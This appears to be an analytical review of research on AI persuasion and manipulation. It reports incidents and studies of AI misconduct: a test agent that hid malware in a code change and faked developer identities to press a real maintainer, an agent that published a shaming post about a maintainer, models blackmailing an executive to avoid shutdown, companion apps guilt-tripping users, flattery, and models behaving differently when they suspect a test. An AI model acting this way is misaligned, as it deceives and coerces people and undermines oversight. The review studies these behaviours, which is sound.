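Even so, the model clearly used far more cues when told to, but this made little difference to people's choices. In the policy experiments, the share who agreed to sign the petition rose only from 39% to 40%, and the share who donated hardly changed. One reason may be that some cues backfire, which an overall count of cues doesn't show. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person moving towards the model's position, while those that blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to.

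That explanation is tentative, because the researchers did not assign individual cues at random. A model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make the appeal look useless even if it helped a little. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) warns of the same problem in its own analysis of tactics. Both versions of the model could also use ordinary arguments, and if these had most of the effect, adding a guilt trip would not change much.

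In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Each person talked with one of three agents: a neutral assistant, an agent with a hidden aim to steer them towards a harmful option, or an agent with the same aim and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option about 42% of the time with either manipulative agent and 13% of the time with the neutral one. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative agent, roughly twice the rate with the neutral one.

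The techniques brought no clear benefit, and they may have made the agent's hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial problems, 29% of people who talked with the agent that had the techniques mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who talked with the agent that had only a hidden aim. Most people still called both agents helpful. This was manipulation by most definitions, but the choices were hypothetical, so the experiment measured stated preferences rather than actions.

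Instructions to manipulate did sometimes increase the model's influence. In the finance experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, 49% of people who already leaned towards the model's side moved much further that way when the model had such instructions, compared with 42% when it had only the covert goal. In health, the instructions raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%. But the researchers did not count manipulative cues in either area, so we don't know whether the cues were responsible. This means that a low count of such cues does not show that a model has little influence.

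### Why the health results differed

In health, the model with only a covert goal did worse than the cards. Among people who already leaned towards the side it was promoting, 50% became much firmer in their view after talking with it, compared with 58% after reading the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model stick closely to its script on medical topics. People rated it as more repetitive in health than in finance or policy, and much less knowledgeable, at 2.8 out of 5 compared with 4.1 and 4.3.

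The cards also differed by topic. The health cards held what looked like reviews by members of a focus group, such as one from someone who was asleep within 15 minutes. The finance cards held comments from analysts, and the policy cards summarised opinions from a web search. The reviews were apparently much more convincing. Only 17% of people who already leaned towards the promoted fund became much firmer in that preference after reading the finance cards, against 58% in health.

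This difference has a large effect on the headline results, because the researchers report each one as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and the ratio compares the odds with the model to the odds with the cards. For people becoming firmer in finance when the model was told to manipulate, it is

$$\frac{316/328}{99/489} \approx 4.8$$

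The results don't show that people are hard to influence about their health, even though the same ratio is only 1.04 in health, which suggests that the model had almost no effect. The ranking of the areas depends heavily on how good the cards were. With this version of the model, 59% of people became much firmer in health, compared with 49% in finance, although these shares are not strictly comparable because the thresholds differ slightly between the two areas.

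Participants in India also differed from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more willing to sign, donate or pay, although fewer of them became firmer in their views. A company that tested only how its model changes opinions in Britain could therefore misjudge how it affects behaviour in India.

### Size, training, instructions and personal details

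These experiments tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so they can't show whether larger models influence people more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The study measured only people's opinions. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

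The design let the researchers vary one thing at a time. The leading models shifted opinions by about 8 to 12 points on average, and the table shows how many points each change added to the average shift.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in initial training, all models | +1.6 |
| The same, with identical later training | +1.8 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | +3.5 |
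| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | +2.3 |
| The same, leading commercial models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Giving the model details about the person | +0.4 |

Size does help. Across all the models, the gain from multiplying the computing used in initial training by a factor $k$ was about

$$1.59 \times \log_{10} k$$

points. A model with 100 times the computing would gain 3.2 points. To gain the 3.5 points that separated the two versions of GPT-4o, a developer relying on size alone would need about 160 times the computing. Among commercial models, which companies had trained further in different ways, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion. Grok 3 used an estimated 12 times as much computing as GPT-4o but moved opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o.

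This method of picking replies is close to the training on users' reactions that companies already do. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

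The small effect of personal details is more surprising, given how much people worry about targeted messages. In some versions, the model knew only the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In others, it also used nine facts such as age and party affiliation. Personalization never added more than one point. This is good evidence that a short personal profile doesn't help much in a political argument, but weaker evidence about an assistant that has read someone's email for a year and knows about their debts and quarrels. An average also can't show whether the details made a large difference to a few people.

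Presenting facts persuaded people more than the psychological techniques the researchers tried, such as storytelling or appeals to the person's own moral values. But the claims were often wrong. When told to give information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors probably came from making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

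This kind of influence is hard to classify as either rational persuasion or manipulation. The model's messages contain reasons and evidence, and there may be no intent to mislead, but people can't check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation.

The best instructions also depend on the model. Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans, using the same request for facts and evidence. GPT-5 won over an extra 20% of people when it was simply told to persuade, but only 11% when it was asked to use facts and evidence. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the request raised the figure from 17% to 20%. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. On immigration, the chatbots shifted 20% of people on average, compared with 14% for a short campaign video. The models agreed to argue the assigned side in almost every conversation.

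Larger models are somewhat more influential when all else is equal, which it rarely is. A developer's later training and instructions can matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing, so a developer could make a very large model less pushy than a small one, and someone without the money to train a large model can make a small one persuasive. These estimates come from models available by spring 2025 and from opinions about politics. They don't measure how size affects a model's ability to plan over weeks or to use someone's files.

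### Opinions and actions

A model that is good at changing opinions may be no better than others at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

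Conversations with the models raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. These were real actions, although signing a petition requires little more than an email address.

The researchers checked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation was 0.05, which is close to zero. The second experiment compared eight strategies and again found no clear link. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques, including emotional appeals and getting people to plan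 when and how they would act, added 23.7 points. With only 15 and eight conditions, the researchers could have missed a modest correlation, but a strong one is unlikely.

The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An agent can therefore change what someone does without changing what she wants, by getting her to act on a view she already holds. Whether this is harmless depends on whether she had a good reason not to act before.

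Models can also influence what people choose when shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports how often 2,012 people chose a sponsored book from a set of five. Random choice would give 20%. In one version of the experiment, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, no more than chance would explain, and in another 61.1% did. The difference shows how much a system's design can affect people's choices, even when every book remains available.

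### Models against paid human persuaders

Whether these effects are large depends partly on what a person could achieve in the same conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, while others exchanged messages about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Whether the promoted answer was right or wrong was decided at random.

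In a quiz with money at stake, people followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The gap was widest when the persuader argued for an answer known to be wrong, which is clearly deception. Claude succeeded in 45.7% of those cases and humans in 35.4%. Quiz takers got 70.2% of the questions right when they worked alone, 55.1% when Claude argued for wrong answers, and 62.4% when humans did. When Claude argued for right answers, they got 82.4% right.

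The model's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points at the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. Compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after Claude had argued for an answer that the quiz taker was confident was wrong, but hardly changed after a human persuader had done so. People can evidently learn to distrust a model, at least when they know enough to recognise its wrong answers. DeepSeek V3, which the researchers tested later, outperformed human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

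Earlier comparisons between models and people gave conflicting results about which was more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that differences in context explain much of the conflict. The human persuaders were also often ordinary survey participants, who may not have tried very hard.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with much stronger human persuaders. The researchers paid the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, as well as 56 elite debaters (including four world champions) and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the political issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The people they tried to persuade were not told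 whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The models moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for debaters, 7.2 for tournament winners, 6.9 for canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary paid participants. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their past conversations. Their effect then rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

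The models normally replied almost at once with about 294 words, while debaters took around a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to replies of similar length and speed, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude was persuasive partly because it used emphatic words such as "completely". In the later study, the models used fewer such words than people did, so the quantity of information seems a better explanation for their lead.

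That lead did not depend on accuracy. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and how strongly people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the number of false claims. In a debate, an opponent would normally challenge false claims, but these conversations had no opponent.

In a final experiment, the researchers also measured action. Canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. The format suited Claude because the canvassers had to type every message and could not paste in prepared text. They might do better face to face.

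Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation may therefore do little lasting harm, unless it leads to a decision that the person can't reverse. Nobody knows what happens if people have such conversations every week.

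### Threats, long relationships and research ethics

None of these experiments tested coercion. The models could appeal to fear or make people feel guilty, but they could not lock anyone out of an account or publish their secrets. Participants could also end the conversation if they wanted to, often after two exchanges. The results therefore do not show how people would respond to an assistant that could do them such harm.

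The conversations were also short, typically between 7 and 14 minutes, and the participants were paid, had no history with the model and did not need it afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that many people would not spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a chatbot outside a study, so the experiments may overstate how much such conversations influence the public. The experiments may also understate the influence of an assistant that someone uses all day.

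Studies of companion chatbots last longer, but usually only for weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people for three weeks and reports that earlier studies of this kind lasted three to five weeks. It cites an estimate that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form, so these studies leave little time to observe what happens afterwards.

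*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared models that sought a relationship with the user and models that avoided one. It treated people coming to want the AI more while liking it less as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked with a relationship-seeking model, one more showed this pattern than would have with the other kind. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects instead of politics, it was one more for every 11. This shows that a model's manner can affect how much people want it, but not whether a model could use that attachment to get something from them, for example by threatening to withdraw.

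Ethics rules explain some of these gaps. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment, so their funds and supplements were imaginary. They had to explain the deception to participants afterwards, with a video and a compulsory quiz. They used their most aggressive instructions only in conversations with simulated people. In those conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 22.3% when it had only a covert goal. The simulated people's behaviour probably explains some of the difference from the conversations with real people.

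Sabour and colleagues rightly screened out people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress, but this means their results don't cover the people a manipulative agent could most easily harm. In the training experiments with simulated users, a model learned to mistreat only the 2% who rewarded it for doing so. An experiment that excludes such people, or reports only averages, would miss that behaviour.

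Safeguards also make the results harder for others to check. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations from their contest but withheld the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research. The transcripts contain personal information, and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

Ethics rules allow some tests of threats. In the extortion games, students lost a few euros by refusing an unfair partner, and researchers could run a similar experiment by giving a language model control over part of a participant's bonus. They could test whether people give in more often to a stated threat than to an unspoken one, and whether they resist more when they can switch to another assistant. But they would learn little about how people respond when they could lose their job or reputation.

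## Reports of agents that pressured people outside games

In the persuasion experiments, a researcher told the model what to argue for. Other reports describe agents that began to pressure people apparently without being told to, often because someone was keeping the agent from finishing its task. The reports come from safety tests, a volunteer's software project and ordinary consumer apps, and some are much better documented than others.

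### A student, a maintainer and two invented developers

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. It had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data. When the permitted routes failed, it wrongly concluded that it could get in by tampering with a program called myNetwork on GitHub, a website where developers share code. It submitted a change with malicious code hidden inside. For the change to take effect, the agent needed approval from the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test.

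According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press for approval of a code change. A computer science student, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the change and publicly warned that it contained malware. Reuters (2026), which checked Demir's account against archived messages and emails, reports that the agent insisted under its first invented name that the change was harmless. It then joined the discussion as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, who agreed. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that Brandt claimed to have reviewed the code independently. The agent also altered the code, said that the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept telling the maintainer to accept the change.

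The maintainer could refuse without penalty, and did, so none of this was a threat. But the agreement between two developers was fake evidence, which most definitions of manipulation would cover. It had some effect on Demir, who told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help check it, and stood by his warning. Using one AI to check another worked here, even though Anthropic had built both.

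AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, though it adds that several cases were close calls whose outcome depended on people's vigilance. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone or told it not to. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

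The agent pressured a maintainer who was not its partner. If the agent had a partner, that was the institute that set the task. Dafoe and colleagues argued that cooperation benefits those who take part, so any harm falls on outsiders, and the maintainer was an outsider in this sense. An Overcooked kitchen has only two cooks, so it can't show how an agent treats a third person who is in the way.

### Asking the model and watching what it does

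During the test, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas". Simulated networks can contain simulated people, so perhaps it mistook the maintainer for one. AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation in October 2026. AISI (2026) describes its investigation as a study of *alignment*, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

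Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the moment just before the agent submitted its change. They edited the written summary of its work so far, which a model relies on during long tasks. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet's responses. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

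With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still went ahead with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

When the researchers asked the model whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for thinking not. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning". The therapy chatbot trained on simulated users' approval similarly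 justified harmful encouragement as good for the user.

Six of the seven models in these replays often went ahead with an attack that they identified, when asked, as harmful to real people. Asking a model about deceiving strangers may therefore reveal little about what it will do in the middle of a hard task.

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the model had already failed several times and could attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

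| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
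| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These figures count attacks, and influencing a human reviewer was only one of the steps a model might take towards an attack, so they are not rates of pressure. They also depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the 100 challenges, but it frequently went ahead in the replays, which began with an attack already prepared. Practical obstacles were the main reason it held back, so its rate might also be higher in challenges where attacking was easier.

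Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked partly because it thought the targets were imaginary, since it wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

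### A blog post about a volunteer

In February 2026, outside any test, an agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Willison (2026) recounts that an account evidently run by an AI had submitted a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had also set this task aside to give beginners some experience.

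Shambaugh believes the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code. If so, it was closer to coercion than the fake developers were, because the agent harmed someone who had refused it. It doesn't meet Nozick's conditions for coercion, since Shambaugh rejected the code before he heard of any consequence and didn't give in afterwards. Even if the post was only retaliation, a maintainer who has read it knows what refusing such an agent may bring and might give way next time without being threatened, much as a cook might avoid the onions after the agent has moved away.

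The agent's code was not accepted, but the agent harmed Shambaugh's reputation. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its post instead of reading his account or the full discussion. According to the Longterm Wiki, the agent later apologised for being "inappropriate and personal".

It is much less clear whether anyone told the agent to do this. Its operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. According to The Decoder, the operator claims to have neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. An anonymous statement is hard to check, and the account's activity log is better evidence. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the post appeared 8 hours in. A program was almost certainly running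 the account, but the log doesn't show what instructions it had.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, which uses a file to describe an agent's personality. Both the operator and the agent can edit this file, and a line in it about standing up to critics might have been enough to prompt the post. Shambaugh thinks that, most likely, the file primed the agent for conflict and the agent researched, wrote and published the post by itself. According to a summary on Slashdot, he puts the chance that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%. The case may therefore be misuse or learned behaviour, or something in between if the operator gave the agent a combative character and then left it alone.

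### Blackmail in a fictional company

In a passage PC Gamer quotes, Shambaugh also asked what would have happened if the agent had known something damaging about him. Researchers at Anthropic had already tested a similar situation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive is about to have it shut down and that he is having an affair. Nobody tells it to use the affair against him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

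These threats were attempted coercion by any of the usual definitions, although no real person received them. The models did not blackmail anyone when the researchers removed both the planned shutdown and any conflict between the agent's goal and the company's plans.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, and the researchers conceded much of this. They had closed off the gentler options and put the compromising emails where the model was bound to read them. A model that has learned from many thrillers may simply continue the story in the expected way. To examine this possibility, the researchers had Opus 4 first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was being tested. This difference is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along.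 But the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The objection applies more to the rates than to the basic finding. The 96% figure comes from a scenario in which blackmail was the obvious move, so it can't be applied to an ordinary office. But the result does show that safety training had not given these models a firm rule against making threats.

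Newer models have done much better on this test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never resorted to blackmail. It was also much more likely than earlier models to say that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspicion, its behaviour got somewhat worse in some tests. It is therefore uncertain how well the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. AISI faced the same uncertainty a year later with far more capable models.

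### Goodbyes and flattery

Pressure in everyday products is milder and reaches many more people. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, where chatbots play a friend or romantic partner. In 37% of cases the chatbot answered with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user would miss. Some replies described the character physically holding the user back, which is coercion only within the fiction because the user can still close the app.

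In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the same tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would give up the app, an effect that a company would miss if it counted only the extra messages. The study examined what the apps wrote but not how developers had built them, so the guilt trips might come from a designer's script, from training that rewards long conversations, or from imitation of clingy characters in fiction. One app aimed at well-being showed no such tactics, so companion chatbots don't have to use them.

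In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. It endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, although some of the company's expert testers felt it was slightly off.

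Flattery is not pressure in the usual sense, because users did not have to give in to anything. The case matters because OpenAI itself linked a change in behaviour to training on user approval, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI had changed several things in the same update, so its explanation is an informed judgement rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

### Rates, records and causes

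One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that agents pressure people only in games or when someone tells them to. Of the cases described here, the AISI case has the strongest evidence. The institute has a record of what the agent did, Reuters confirmed the exchange from the other party's side, and the model's developer examined the incident separately.

The frequency of such behaviour can be estimated for AISI's test because the total number of runs is known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. But most of the unsanctioned actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. If one run in 43 is the right count for a campaign like the one against the maintainer, the 95% confidence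 interval for the true rate of such campaigns is from below 0.1% to about 12%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, but some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The rate would also apply only to a model with open internet access and no filters.

Two larger searches give some idea of how rare the worst behaviour is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and internal logs, after Claude models had broken into outside systems in four other incidents. A first filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. AISI has scanned around 40,000 of its own past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's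 scan is reasonable evidence that such break-ins are rare in those records, but poor evidence about pressure on people, because the first filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which a guilt trip in a chat window would not leave.

Which cases get reported also depends on how easily they can be detected. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get past GitHub's checks when it created accounts for fake developers. Creating the accounts therefore helped expose the agent, but nothing the fake developers wrote to people triggered the alarm. Demir could prove his suspicion by running the code, and the agent that attacked Shambaugh did so in public. If an agent privately talked someone into something harder to check, there would probably be no report. But stories about rogue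 agents spread widely while millions of uneventful runs go unmentioned, so the reports could make the problem look either rarer or more common than it is.

Secondary records can introduce errors. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary that says a British government lab developed the agent, when the lab had only tested it. The news site Ars Technica published quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written and later admitted that an AI had made them up. AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) uses the word "allegedly" and reproduces Shambaugh's own post, so it is not an independent second source.

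The reports' evidence is weakest on what caused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect training that favours completing tasks, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information about how the models were trained. Some of the cases could just as plausibly be explained by models imitating the false identities and blackmail plots common in human writing, or by instructions that made honest success look impossible. None of the reports describes an agent trained with a partner for a shared reward, as the Overcooked agents were, so they don't show that learning to cooperate led to the behaviour.

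A cleaner test would train two copies of one model identically, except that one is rewarded for how people respond, and then give both a task that a person can block. Williams and colleagues came close when they trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, but those users only rated replies. We would learn more about causes from repeating the comparison with a simulated maintainer who can refuse a request than from another incident report.

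## Training goals, tests and laws meant to limit pressure on people

A developer can train an assistant towards a goal that gives it less incentive to steer people, but this doesn't stop an operator from choosing a bad goal or telling a well-trained model to manipulate people. Most safeguards address either misuse or learned behaviour, but not both.

Williams and colleagues tried safety examples and judge models on their chatbots. Both methods keep the reward for pleasing users and are meant to limit its effects, while other proposals change the reward.

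### Working out what the person wants

In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, train the assistant to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action, $a^R_t$ is the assistant's, and $\theta$ now stands for the person's goal. The assistant never sees $\theta$. It has to infer it from what she does, and it may gain by asking or waiting. Fooling her earns nothing, because the reward depends on her actual goal and not on her rating. The chatbot that lied about bookings would have scored nothing for a trip it hadn't booked.

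Uncertainty also changes how an agent should respond to resistance. Suppose onion soup is worth 1 point per step to any partner. Tomato soup is worth 2 to a partner who simply hasn't heard of the bonus, and nothing to one who really wants onion soup. If the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that she wants onion soup, tomatoes are worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ points on average, and blocking the onions could pay in a long game. Then she tries to get round the agent. If people who want onion soup do this 90% of the time and others 30% of the time, the chance that she wants it rises to

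$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.67$$

Tomatoes are now worth only about 0.67 points, so the agent should step aside. With a fixed score, the agent's best response to the same resistance was to block her again.

This protection depends on the agent having real doubts about what she wants. If it had started only 5% sure that she wanted onion soup, her resistance would have raised that to about 14%. Tomatoes would still have been worth about 1.7 points, so the agent should have kept blocking.

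### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used the building game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct block placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

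A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building so it could place the blocks instead.

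The AssistanceZero method trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of moves, as chess programs do. It practised with a partner model based on 18 recorded sessions by five people. In five minutes, real people finished 42% of a house. Models that assumed people build almost perfectly finished about 96%, while the best partner model, which combined imitation with planning, finished 44%. With this simulated partner, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the partner's building actions from 245 to 179.

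In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it in four ways, in random order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant responded to the correction by breaking the others.

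The study is good evidence that developers can train such assistants for complicated tasks, but it doesn't show that the assistants manipulate people less, since this one couldn't talk and nobody tested it for steering. The case for safety still depends on the theory, which assumes the person's goal stays fixed. If an assistant can change what someone wants, the problem of Bob and the conspiracy theories arises again.

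Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models in which the actions are messages and the hidden goal is a written task. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant could still raise its score by fooling the judge, though not by fooling the simulated user, and the booking chatbot did drift towards tactics that its judge was less likely to notice. An operator could also write the company's sales target into the task, and the assistant would work just as hard to infer what the company wanted.

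### Keeping a person's options open

Another approach avoids guessing at goals. It rewards the agent for a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much her actions affect what happens next. In Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the empowerment of person $i$ in situation $s$, looking $H$ steps ahead, is

$$E_i^H(s; \pi_A) = I(A^i_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

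Here $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy, $A^i_{0:H-1}$ are the person's next $H$ actions, and $S_H$ is the situation that follows. The *mutual information* $I$ measures how much knowing the person's actions narrows down the outcome.

If someone picks at random among four moves that lead to four different squares, her empowerment one step ahead is 2 bits. If walls block two of the moves, both leave her where she is, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If walls block all four, it falls to zero. An agent with this goal has a reason not to stand in front of the onions or lock someone out of her files. It has much less reason not to lie, because falsely announcing that the onions had run out would leave every path in the kitchen open.

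The assistant's training goal also gives no weight to anyone but the user. Yang and colleagues tested this in five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes to clear or block paths. They trained the assistant either to empower the user or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

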